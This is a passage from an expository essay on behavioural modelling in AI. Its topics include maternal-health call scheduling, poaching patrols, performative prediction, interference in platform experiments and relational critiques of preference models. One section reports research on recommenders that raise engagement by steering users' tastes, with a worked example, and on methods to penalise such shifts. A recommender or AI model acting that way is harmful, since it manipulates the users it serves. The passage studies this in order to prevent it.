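This version used two-stage learning, in which a program first finds the probabilities that best predict the recorded weeks and then calculates the indices from them. But ARMMAN needs a good list of mothers to call more than it needs accurate probabilities. Suppose two mothers have true indices of 1.0 and 0.9, and there is time to call only one. A model that estimates 0.94 and 0.96 is nearly right about both but ranks the wrong mother first, while a model that estimates 1.5 and 0.5 ranks them correctly despite much larger errors.

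Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. The program predicts the probabilities, calculates the indices, and uses past records to estimate how much mothers would have listened if health workers had followed those indices. It then traces that result back through each step to work out how to adjust the probabilities. On every dataset in the experiments of *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), decision-focused learning led to better decisions than two-stage learning, even though two-stage learning made the best predictions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that in the deployed system, better overall accuracy could accompany worse performance.

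A second trial compared the two methods on 9,000 mothers in three equal groups. For six weeks, health workers called 300 mothers a week in each of two groups. The third group, which received no calls, had 1,765 drops. Verma and colleagues report that decision-focused learning cut this number by 31 per cent and two-stage learning by 10 per cent. In the 2021 trial, two-stage learning had cut drops by 32 per cent, even though workers reached a smaller share of the group each week. The two trials used different mothers and estimated the probabilities differently, but the gap is a reason not to put much weight on the exact size of either effect.

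More listening is only useful if it improves health. For *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) enrolled 34,453 mothers. They later surveyed some of those who had answered a call, and similar mothers in the control group whom the algorithm would have chosen to call. Among respondents, 31 per cent of the mothers who had received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, against 24 per cent of the control group (p = 0.041), and 84 per cent reported a birth weight in the expected range, against 77 per cent (p = 0.008). The researchers also count a rise in iron supplements as significant, but its p-value was 0.098.

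This evidence is weaker than that from the listening trials. The researchers tabulated 22 questions, so about one would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The results come from two of the three cohorts, and the third showed no significant difference. Also, every mother in the treated group had answered a health worker's call, while the control group included mothers who might not have answered.

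### What a longer history adds

The two-state model treats a mother who missed one week after months of listening the same as one who has not listened for ten weeks. Danassis, Verma and colleagues checked this against the records of about 12,000 participants in the same programme in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023). They estimated models in which next week's behaviour depends on the previous two weeks, three weeks, and so on up to seven. The fit, measured by the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded behaviour, improved by about 10 per cent with two weeks of history and by up to 23 per cent with seven.

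ARMMAN also runs Kilkari, a programme of India's health ministry that reaches more than three million women at a time. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, found that including six weeks of history improved the model's fit by up to 15 per cent. History matters because Kilkari automatically removes women who listen to less than a quarter of the message for six weeks in a row. A model based only on whether a woman listened this week can't predict whether she is about to lose the service.

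These figures don't prove that individual mothers have long memories. Both teams calculated the fit on the same records they had used to estimate the probabilities, and on those records a model with more history can't fit worse. They also pooled all the mothers. Suppose half of them listen in 90 per cent of weeks and the other half in 10 per cent, and that past weeks have no effect on the next one. A mother who listened last week then has an 82 per cent chance of listening again, and one who listened in both of the last two weeks has an 89 per cent chance. Her history improves the forecast because it indicates which half she is probably in. SAHELI already allows for some of these differences by giving different groups of mothers different probabilities.

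For forecasting, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, and a system with no other information should use the history. Kilkari collects no personal details, so its designers could not match new women to earlier ones by age or income as SAHELI does. Lalan and colleagues instead forecast each woman's listening from how much she listened in the last four weeks. They estimate how long she is likely to keep listening with and without one intervention, such as a visit from a community health worker, and prioritize the women with the highest ratio between the two estimates. In a simulation with 4,000 women over eight weeks, this produced 49.6 extra hours of listening, compared with 31.5 hours when interventions were assigned at random.

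Danassis and colleagues had used the same ratio on SAHELI's data. In their simulation, it prevented 91 per cent more drops than the Whittle index. Neither team had tested its method in the field. When a simulated choice differed from what had happened, another history-based forecasting model supplied the mother's response, so these tests somewhat favoured methods that use history.

SAHELI therefore succeeded in its trials even though it makes an assumption that is probably false. The trials show that its ranking finds mothers whom a call will help, which is what ARMMAN needed. A ranking can be right despite many errors in the probabilities behind it, as the example with two mothers shows. But the trials don't support using the same probabilities for other predictions, such as how many mothers will still be listening in a year or what would happen if health workers rang the same mother every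 week. Decision-focused learning makes such uses even riskier, because it chooses probabilities by how useful the resulting calls are, not by how accurate the probabilities are.

### When a system gains by changing tastes

A mother's transition probabilities may stay the same while she starts and stops listening. Tastes can change too, and a recommender may be one of the causes. Suppose the video app's user now gets a satisfaction of 6 from an evening's documentary and 5 from a clip. After 20 evenings of clips, the user's tastes would shift so that a clip gave 8 and a documentary 3.

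A system that maximises tonight's satisfaction shows the documentary, which gives 6 each evening, or 600 over 100 evenings. A system that plans for all 100 evenings can do better by showing only clips. These give 5 for each of the first 20 evenings and 8 for each of the remaining 80, once the user's tastes have shifted, for a total of 740. The system can find this plan without being programmed to manipulate anyone, as long as it plans ahead and its model of the user includes the shift. Platforms that choose ranking formulas by their effect on retention over many months may favour such shifts without planning them, because a formula that moves users' tastes towards what the platform offers will look successful.

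Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and argued that designers should estimate how a recommender would change its users before they release it. Their method trains a model on past interactions, including how users' choices changed after different recommendations, to forecast the changes a new recommender would cause. The designers also define a range of safe shifts, for example those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for causing shifts outside that range. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

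It is hard to know which shifts in a person's tastes are safe. Nobody can observe how those tastes would have developed without recommendations, and some changes that a system causes are welcome. Someone who learns to enjoy opera through a series of good recommendations would not want the designers to have prevented it.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues generalised the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function is part of the state, so an action can change what the person wants as well as what they get. They showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want. The example shows why it is hard to say what the system should maximise instead. 100 documentaries are worth 600 and 100 clips 500 by the user's original tastes, but 300 and 800 by the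 tastes the user would have after watching clips. Using the original tastes would rule out the clips, but also the opera. If every possible version of the person had to approve, the system could do little.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a well-aligned system should do when people's preferences change, and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or was too cautious. They also found that planning over a shorter period helps in part. A system that optimises only for immediate results has no incentive to change people's later preferences, but it can still change them by accident.

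### People who are still learning what they like

Choices can also change while preferences stay fixed. A person who is new to films might try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

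One possibility is that the person has no regret in the long run. Regret is the total reward of always choosing the best option, minus the total reward the person actually got:

regret after T choices = T × r(best option) − (r(first choice) + … + r(choice T))

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify what such a person likes best by assuming it is whatever they chose last. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but the observer's total loss is at most slightly more than the person's own regret. The observer can't always tell how strong the preferences are. If thrillers are worth 10 to the person, comedies might be worth 9 or 1. Either way, the person ends up watching thrillers almost all the time, and the two cases can produce the same record of choices.

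The observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes. Suppose the person always follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of each reward that approach the true values. If thrillers are better by one point and β is 1, the person will eventually choose a comedy 27 per cent of the time, and the observer can calculate the one-point gap from that share. The paper proves that this works if the person's estimates improve fast enough and the observer knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance.

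These results assume that people's true preferences stay fixed, which is often uncertain. In the first example of the video app, the user chose the clip on 45 of the first 50 evenings and on 28 of the last 50. The record of choices would be the same whether the user discovered that documentaries are better than expected or the app changed the user's tastes. The later choices are better evidence of what the user wanted all along if the user made a discovery, but they are evidence of what the app did if it changed the user's tastes.

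### Poachers as rational attackers

A person whose tastes drift may not know that a model of them exists, but poachers have good reason to watch the people trying to predict them. Early work on planning patrols came from airport and aircraft security and used a Stackelberg game, in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker then responds. The defender sets the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker observes these probabilities and chooses the target with the best expected payoff.

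This is an extreme assumption about behaviour. Suppose two areas have equally many animals, and rangers cover one with a probability of 20 per cent and the other with 50 per cent. A perfectly rational poacher always goes to the first area, and would do the same if the figures were 49 and 50 per cent. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, describe the model that replaced this assumption. It builds on quantal response, economists' name for rules under which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of attacking target i is

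q(i) ∝ exp(w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty)

where the last two terms are what the attacker gains by succeeding and loses by getting caught. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the weights come from data, so attackers can care more or less about patrols than an expected payoff would imply. If w₁ is −4, the poacher in the example goes to the less guarded area 77 per cent of the time.

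Sinha and colleagues then tried a more flexible model, which assumes only that small changes in patrols lead to limited changes in attacks. They tested it on 655 poaching attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012. Its prediction error was 2.15, compared with 2.90 for the standard quantal response model. The standard model did better in an experiment in which people recruited online played the attacker. The researchers suggest that the experiment provided too few attacks for the flexible model to learn from, and that real poachers may behave in more complicated ways than the online players.

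Better predictions did not always lead to better patrols. The researchers explain that if rangers have patrolled in almost the same way every month, a model can score well by predicting poaching accurately under those patrols alone. But the planner will use the model to choose among patrols that nobody has tried. Data on a thousand attacks under one patrol strategy may therefore be less useful for planning than data on a few hundred attacks under many strategies.

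Later systems dropped the formula. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses machine learning to predict where rangers will find signs of poaching, based on features such as rivers, roads and animal density. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested it by sending rangers to areas it rated as high, medium or low risk, without telling them which was which. In the first test in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares. In a test in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, the figures were 17 of 36, 7 of 34 and 1 of 13.

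This is good evidence that the system can predict where poachers go, but weaker evidence that it can predict where they will go once rangers start following its advice. PAWS includes the amount of patrolling in the previous period as an input, in case patrols deter poachers, but leaves the algorithm to estimate any effect.

### Patrols that move poachers

Measuring deterrence is harder than it sounds, because rangers find more snares where they look harder. If they patrol an area heavily one month and lightly the next, they will record less poaching in the second month even if the poachers have changed nothing. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, allowed for this with data from the two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. They modelled the log-odds of finding poaching in each square as

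attractiveness of the square + β × current patrols + γ × past patrols

β measures how much easier snares are to find with more patrolling. A negative γ means that patrols deter poachers, and γ was negative for every period in both parks. When the researchers compared whole years, one standard deviation more patrolling in the previous year lowered the odds of finding poaching by about 26 per cent.

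Poachers in Queen Elizabeth National Park rarely see the rangers. Of 89,491 patrol observations there, 2,063 were of poaching activity and 111 were of the poachers themselves. The researchers expected poachers to react more to losing their snares than to patrols they hadn't noticed. In six of eight comparisons, past discoveries of poaching deterred poachers more than past patrolling did.

Some poachers seem to have moved elsewhere in response to patrols. Rangers were more likely to find poaching in a square if they had found more of it in neighbouring squares in the previous period. That is weak evidence of displacement, because poaching could cluster in certain parts of the park. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis for Queen Elizabeth National Park, using the amount of patrolling nearby instead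 of the number of discoveries. More patrolling in neighbouring squares was also followed by more poaching. This is better evidence, though rangers don't choose their routes at random and may patrol near places where they expect poaching.

The researchers built both effects into a model for planning patrols. Because data on poachers are scarce, they treated some parts of the poachers' behaviour as uncertain, such as how attractive each square is to them, and looked for a plan that minimises the maximum regret. A plan's maximum regret is the most extra wildlife the park could lose by using it instead of the best possible plan, across all plausible values of the uncertain parts. The chosen plan may not be the best for any particular type of poacher, but a mistake about the poachers will do limited harm.

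### Predictions that change what they predict

When a model forecasts poaching in an area and rangers are sent there, their patrols can prevent the poaching it predicted. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, named such cases and gave a general theory of them. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, whereas in performative prediction they come from D(θ), which depends on the model θ in use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that result from its own use.

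Suppose poachers set 20 snares in an area that no one patrols. Rangers then patrol in proportion to the forecast f, and the number of snares falls to 20 − 0.5f. A model trained before the patrols began forecasts 20 snares, and rangers find 10. After retraining, the model forecasts 10, so rangers patrol less and the number of snares rises to 15. Further rounds give 12.5, then 13.75, and the forecast settles at about 13.3, which matches the number of snares poachers then set. If each extra snare in the forecast removed more than one real snare, the forecasts would swing further each time instead of settling. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

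A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most useful one. The original forecast of 20 snares was too high by ten, but enough rangers went out in response to keep the number down to 10. The stable forecast of 13.3 is exactly right, but it results in 3.3 more snares in the ground.

Performative prediction doesn't specify why people react. Strategic classification does, in a theory that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. A designer announces a rule f that scores people on their features x, such as a credit history. Each person can change their features to x′ at a cost, and chooses x′ to maximise

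f(x′) − cost of moving from x to x′

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth 100 euros to each applicant, and raising a score costs 2 euros a point without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Everyone with a score between 551 and 599 then raises it to exactly 600, and nobody below 550 does. The bank can restore its original standard by raising the cut-off to 650, because the loan is worth the expense of reaching that score only for people who began at 600 or more. But a good applicant who began at 601 now has to spend 98 euros to qualify, when before they had to spend nothing.

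This theory assumes that people know the rule, know how much effort or money each change would take, and respond perfectly. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues criticised that assumption in 2021, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. The theory predicts sudden jumps in how a population responds, such as no applicants scoring from 551 to 599 and a cluster at 600, but real data often show no such jumps. In the theory, stable models also cease to exist if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. Designing for perfect responses also tends to place a heavy burden on people who deserve a good result. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest adding noise to the model of people's responses, much as quantal response did for poachers.

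The poaching data also give reason to doubt that people respond optimally, since poachers almost never see the patrols. But poachers do respond to them, so it would be just as wrong to assume that they ignore the rangers.

### Reacting to a prediction nobody made

People may even respond to a model that doesn't exist. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), participants could take either two boxes or only the second. The first box always contained one dollar. The second contained three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The experimenters told participants that the contents were already fixed. Since the choice can't change them, taking both boxes always pays one dollar more. The set-up comes from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle philosophers have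 disagreed about since the 1960s.

In the first study, 41 per cent of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when they thought a random device had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent. Across both studies, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The system made no prediction from data about the participants.

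In the comparison group, between 15 and 26 per cent of people gave up the dollar with a random device, where they had nothing to gain by it, so the paper's statement that over 40 per cent treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour is too strong. The AI added 15 points in the first study and about 28 in the second. The effect was not specific to AI. In a third study, where participants read stories about situations such as a job interview, a prediction by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than one by an AI.

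Naito and Shirado don't think the choice is necessarily irrational. Someone who believes that the AI is usually right may treat their own decision as evidence of what is in the box. If p is the chance that the AI is right, taking one box pays 3p on average and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − p), so one box is better if p is above two thirds. But participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who took one box did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both. At 62 per cent, even this reasoning favours taking both boxes, by about 28 cents. The participants' stated beliefs therefore don't fully explain their choices, and neither would a model in which people respond optimally to the system they think they face.

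In a fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Fewer of them took one box as the rounds went on, but 31 per cent still did so in the last round, about twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study. For the other half, the AI always predicted one box, and their behaviour hardly changed. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 51 to 59 per cent over the five rounds. The predictions were fixed from the start, so the rise came only from changes in people's choices, but an engineer who looked only at those figures might conclude that the system was learning.

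## Assuming that people choose independently of one another

People react to each other as well as to predictions, but many behavioural models leave this out. SAHELI assumed that calls to one mother didn't affect whether other mothers listened. Similarly, a model that treats each square of a park separately will miss poachers who move to a neighbouring square to avoid a patrol.

Critics of such models object to two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The technical assumption is that nobody's behaviour depends on what happens to anybody else. Such dependence is called interference. The philosophical assumption, often called atomism, is that one can describe what a person wants without mentioning their relationships, roles and institutions.

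Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Two strangers who want the same holiday flat interfere with each other, because only one can book it, even if neither cares what other people want. A retired nurse may give money to a hospital because of values learned on the wards. Those values are social, but the hospital can safely treat the nurse as independent of other donors when it tests two versions of its donation page. So an engineer who worries about interference can still think that a utility function describes a person well, and a philosopher can reject atomism without objecting to the way companies run experiments.

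### A test that misses half the effect

Suppose the designers of the video app add a button for sending clips to friends. Having the button adds 2 minutes to a person's daily use. Receiving clips from friends adds up to 2 more, in proportion to the share of friends who have the button:

extra minutes = 2 × (1 with the button, 0 without) + 2 × (share of friends with the button)

The designers give the button to a randomly chosen half of all users, so on average half of everyone's friends have it. Users with the button gain 2 + 1 = 3 minutes and users without it gain 0 + 1 = 1 minute, so the test measures a gain of 2 minutes. But if the designers give the button to everyone, each user gains 2 + 2 = 4 minutes. The test misses half the effect because users without the button benefit too.

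The usual remedy is to randomise clusters of connected people instead of individuals. Suppose the designers sort users into groups of friends and give the button to half of the groups. Suppose also that 80 per cent of each user's friends are in the same group as the user, and that half of the other friends have the button. A user with the button gains 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 minutes, because 90 per cent of their friends also have it. A user without it gains 0.2 minutes, because 10 per cent of their friends have it. The measured effect is now 3.6 minutes, much closer to 4.

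This costs precision, because people in the same group tend to behave alike and so provide less separate information. With groups of equal size, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups

With groups of 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.01 between choices within a group, the designers would need 11 times as many users to get the same precision as if people chose independently.

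### Measured cases

In a market, interference tends to make a test overstate an effect, because people compete. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Airbnb charged guests higher fees on some listings than on others for six days in March 2019. The researchers had sorted the 2.6 million listings in the experiment into clusters that the same guests tended to look at. They randomised each listing separately in a quarter of the clusters, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment.

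When the researchers randomised listings separately, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When they randomised whole clusters, the estimated reduction was 0.277, probably because fewer guests saw both kinds of listing and moved to the cheaper ones. Each guest who did so moved a booking from the high-fee group to the low-fee group. If Airbnb raised the fee everywhere, guests would have no cheaper listings to move to. About 20 per cent of the first estimate was therefore due to interference, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because guests also compare listings from different clusters.

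The listings interfered with each other because the same guests saw them. This didn't require guests to influence each other, and apparently it didn't require hosts to do so either, since only about a fifth of hosts had looked at a competing listing in their area in the previous month.

The experiment also shows that randomising listings in clusters gives a less precise estimate than randomising the same number separately. The standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was 0.013 with 0.65 million listings randomised separately and 0.012 with 1.96 million randomised in clusters. For the same precision, the clustered test would need roughly two and a half times as many listings.

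*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger gap at Facebook. The company tested giving more prominence to job advertisements with few applications. When it randomised users, applications to jobs that had none so far rose by 71.8 per cent (plus or minus 5.1 points). When it randomised whole commuting zones, so that people who might apply for the same jobs usually saw the same ranking, the rise was 49.7 per cent (plus or minus 17.8). In the first test, users with the new ranking often applied to a job before anyone in the comparison group did. A later application from the comparison group then no longer counted as the job's first, which lowered that group's count and inflated the measured rise.

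Randomising by zone also let Facebook measure the effect on employers, who in an ordinary test would receive applications from both groups of users. Employers became an estimated 17 per cent more likely to post another job, but the margin of error was nearly 16 points, so the effect could be close to zero.

LinkedIn wants to measure how a change to the feed affects the people who write posts. If it randomises viewers one by one, about half of every writer's audience gets the new feed, so there are no writers with an unaffected audience to compare against. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn assigns viewers to the same group as the writers they see most. At first, 30 per cent of the average writer's audience, weighted by how often they saw the posts, was still in the wrong group. Discarding every writer for whom this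 share exceeded 20 per cent removed 85 per cent of writers and barely reduced the average share, because the discarded writers' viewers still saw the remaining writers' posts. Removing the few writers with the highest shares in each round, then reassigning their viewers, cut the average to 17.5 per cent and kept 83 per cent of writers.

An analyst can also correct for the mixing that remains. Suppose the new feed goes to 80 per cent of the audience of writers in the treated group and 20 per cent of the audience of other writers. The test then captures 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the effect, so the analyst divides the result by 0.6. In doing so, the analyst still assumes that each additional viewer with the new feed changes a writer's behaviour by the same amount, and that the effect does not spread beyond that writer.

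Clusters are not always worth using. If friends added at most 0.1 minutes to the use of the video app's button, an ordinary test would be wrong by at most 0.1 minutes, and the extra noise from clusters could easily be greater. Karrer and colleagues expect that many changes at Facebook don't need clusters, and they chose their two published cases to illustrate the method. But they think that companies often ignore interference because doing so is convenient, without knowing whether it matters. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) reports that platforms often keep the simpler designs despite the bias, because they are easier to run and give less noisy results.

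### Wanting things for other people

The philosophical objection would remain even if every experiment dealt with interference perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two ways other people shape what a person wants. Someone may follow a social norm because it is convenient, or the concern may be part of what the person cares about, as with a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's commitment to equality. A system designed only to find what is best for the individual will miss the second kind. For instance, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but that answer leaves out what they think the chatbot owes the stories' authors.

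One response is to put other people into the utility function. Suppose a parent would get a value of 6 from a thriller and 4 from a musical, while their child would get 2 and 9. If the parent gives the child's enjoyment half the weight of their own, then

value of the thriller = 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7

value of the musical = 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

If a parent picks a musical to watch with their child, a model that leaves out the child would infer that the parent prefers musicals and would recommend them on evenings when the child is away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such models as a partial solution.

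Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer partial solutions to their other complaints too. Designers can make the reward depend on the context, give each option several values instead of one, or try to infer what people would want if they knew more. These additions address most of the objection that models of preference cannot describe real people. They also agree that a single reward function can be adequate for a limited task such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade off one consideration against another.

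Their more fundamental objection is that even a complete description of someone's preferences would not settle which ones an AI system should serve. People adapt to what is available to them, so a person in an oppressive family may stop wanting an education. A model with social inputs could predict this accurately and attribute it to the family. But neither the model nor more data about the person's choices could settle whether a system that helps this person should act on the preference.

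Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's values, would not claim that one of two incomparable options is better, and would refuse to harm others. They argue that preference training already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than which answer they would like for themselves.

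This is a strong argument about what an AI system should aim for, but it doesn't remove the need for a behavioural model. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, an assistant that follows agreed standards still has to learn what each user wants. It can get that wrong in all the same ways as a system designed to satisfy preferences. The proposal also shifts part of the difficulty to agreeing on the standards, since people who disagree about values may disagree about what makes a good assistant.

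### Relational accounts of people

Dignum (2022) goes further in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* and questions the idea of a rational individual that much AI research relies on. She draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity is rooted in connections with others, and on feminist theories in which the right thing to do depends on the relationships involved. Dignum argues that people's actions mostly come from habits, conventions, power structures and split-second decisions, and that designers can't optimise a utility function they don't fully know. She also objects that AI systems usually don't account for how their own actions change the situation.

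The last point is sound, as the patrols that displaced poachers show. The others are weaker than they look. Economists and engineers fit models because they don't know people's utilities, and a model of one person can include habits, as the work on Overcooked players did. Dignum concedes that models of rational choice apply to a wide range of situations, produce hypotheses that data can refute, and combine generality and predictive power in a way that other approaches do not. She doesn't set out an alternative model to compare with them, and says that no single model is enough.

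In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) criticises the habit of studying people in isolation, as when psychologists test memory by asking someone in a laboratory to recall meaningless words. She regards people as parts of complex systems, always changing and without clear boundaries. Following the philosopher Paul Cilliers, she argues that a perfect model of such a system would have to be as complex as the system itself. Any usable model must therefore leave something out, and nobody can be sure that the omission is irrelevant. She concludes that precisely predicting what a person will do is impossible in principle, even with more data and computing power.

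The conclusion is plausible, but it rules out less than it seems to. Birhane quotes a comparison of living bodies to hurricanes, whose paths forecasters predict well enough to evacuate the right towns. She says that she doesn't oppose all prediction, and that people's general patterns can be predictable within a certain context and time. Most of the models in use are meant to predict no more than that. For example, a choice rule that gives the clip a 73 per cent chance doesn't predict with certainty what will happen tonight.

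Birhane's best evidence is about predictions over years rather than days. She cites a project in which researchers used a rich set of data to predict how the lives of children from vulnerable families would turn out. None of the models was accurate, and the best were only slightly better than a very simple one. This is a good reason not to use such predictions to make decisions about children. It is weaker evidence for a relational view, because it doesn't show that a model with more information about relationships would have done better, and by Birhane's own argument that model might have failed too.

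### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to proposing a replacement. They object that a preference records that someone ranks A above B, but not why. A person may put a career before relationships out of ambition or under pressure, and the ranking is the same. When one group wants more free speech online and another wants more moderation, a model of preferences represents this as a difference in taste and cannot represent the reasons with which the two groups might persuade each other.

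Economists have tried to fix this by disregarding choices influenced by addiction, or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that the preferences themselves don't determine this. They also doubt that it is enough to write values down in ordinary language, as companies do in the principles they give to chatbots, because such text may not specify what a value is or how one value supports another.

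They propose "thick models of value", which represent values and norms together with the reasons and relationships that give them their purpose. Such a model should distinguish a lasting value from a craving or a fad, represent things people value together, such as trust in a community, and apply a person's values to new situations. For example, if a user asks for help with their health, an assistant with a thick model might infer that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

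The first of these aims faces the same problem that Edelman and colleagues find in the economists' repairs, because a designer needs a view of what a value is to separate a value from a craving. Edelman and colleagues appeal to what most people would recognise as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable, so the advantage of a thick model would be that it makes the assumption explicit. Researchers could, however, test the third aim. If reasons carry over to new situations better than rankings do, a model that contains reasons should better predict which choices people will approve of in those situations. Edelman and colleagues mention early proofs of concept but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

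### Individual remedies for shared problems

A model of separate individuals can also influence which remedies designers consider. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make this argument about public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They say that behavioural scientists, including themselves, have too often tried to improve people's choices within a system when the system was causing the problem. One of their examples is the personal carbon footprint, an idea promoted by the oil company BP, which directs attention to household behaviour rather than energy policy. They argue that interventions aimed at individuals usually have small effects and can weaken support for larger reforms.

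Six experiments published in 2019 by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein provide some evidence for the second claim. Support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. It recovered when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that the harm came from exaggerated hopes for the default, which advocates of such policies can avoid encouraging.

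Chater and Loewenstein's argument is compatible with models of individual choice. A carbon tax works because people and companies respond to prices, and a model of individuals can forecast that response. The danger is in treating the system around those individuals as fixed. The Kilkari health programme removes women who listen too little, so a model used to choose which women to visit can help women stay enrolled. But it can't show that a more lenient removal rule might keep more of them enrolled unless someone includes the rule in the model.

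A new rule or tax reaches everyone at once, so people respond to the changed behaviour of others as well as to the rule or tax itself. Because of this interference, an experiment on scattered individuals can make a remedy seem well understood on a small scale while showing little about what would happen if it were applied widely.

### Individual models with social inputs

Individual models can include the influence of other people. The formula for the video app's button predicts each person's use separately, with the share of friends who have the button as one of its inputs. A model of the parent can likewise include the weight given to a child's enjoyment. It is easy to add such inputs but hard to estimate their effects. Friends who use the app for similar amounts of time may be influencing each other, may have become friends because they have similar tastes, or may all have the same long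 bus journey. To separate these explanations, the designers need an experiment that varies whether a person's friends have the button.

There is also a moral case for treating people as individuals, because a model that uses more information about someone's connections can be more accurate on average and still treat that person unfairly. A lender might predict repayment more accurately by including how reliably an applicant's friends repay their loans, but it would then turn away some reliable applicants because their friends are unreliable. Birhane's own examples show the danger of judging people by patterns in a group. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women.

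Relational thinkers need not accept such uses. In the version of Ubuntu that Dignum describes, nobody's rights outweigh anyone else's, and every member of a community deserves a hearing. Treating relationships as a reason to care for a person is different from using them as evidence against that person. A relational ethics can therefore conflict with a predictor built on social connections, so supporting one does not imply supporting the other.

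### What a relational model would have to predict

One kind of experiment already supports adding social inputs to models of individuals. If users and listings were independent, randomising individuals and randomising clusters would give the same answer, apart from chance. At Facebook and Airbnb, the two methods gave different answers. For any outcome with that much interference, a model that includes connections can predict the effect of a full launch better than one that leaves them out. The engineers achieved this with a richer model of individuals, without adopting any view about what a person is.

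A model based on the philosophical accounts would have to do more. Suppose the child in the earlier example leaves home. A model of the parent's past choices will keep recommending musicals. A model that gives weight to the child's enjoyment and tracks who is in the room will switch to thrillers. A thick model might record that the parent chose musicals to spend an evening with the child, and predict that the parent will now prefer a weekly phone call to any film.

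Researchers could interview several hundred people before a change such as a move, a retirement or a birth, and have each model forecast what those people will choose and what they will approve of a year later. A fair test would compare the thick model with a language model given the same interviews but no special structure for values, since otherwise the thick model might do better only because it had more information. Neither Dignum nor Birhane offers a model that could be tested this way. Birhane might also object to the test, because she argues for putting understanding before prediction. Edelman and colleagues would have less reason to object, since they promise that values will carry over to new situations.

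## Using one model for everyone

People's choices of film differ because their tastes and habits differ, though circumstances may also matter, such as whether a parent is watching with a child. Designers therefore have to decide how much of a model to share between people. Using one set of parameters for everyone requires little data from each person but may describe nobody accurately. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids that problem, but few people supply enough data to do this.

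### Between one average and a model for each person

Suppose the video app's users pick the clip 73 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between users. The designers could use that average to forecast every user's choices, which statisticians call complete pooling. The typical error would then be 15 points, however long a user keeps the app. If they instead used only each user's own record, they would avoid this bias, but the forecasts would be very noisy at first, with a typical error of 21 points after four evenings.

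Partial pooling combines the two. It treats each person's rate as a draw from a distribution that everyone shares, and estimates the rate as

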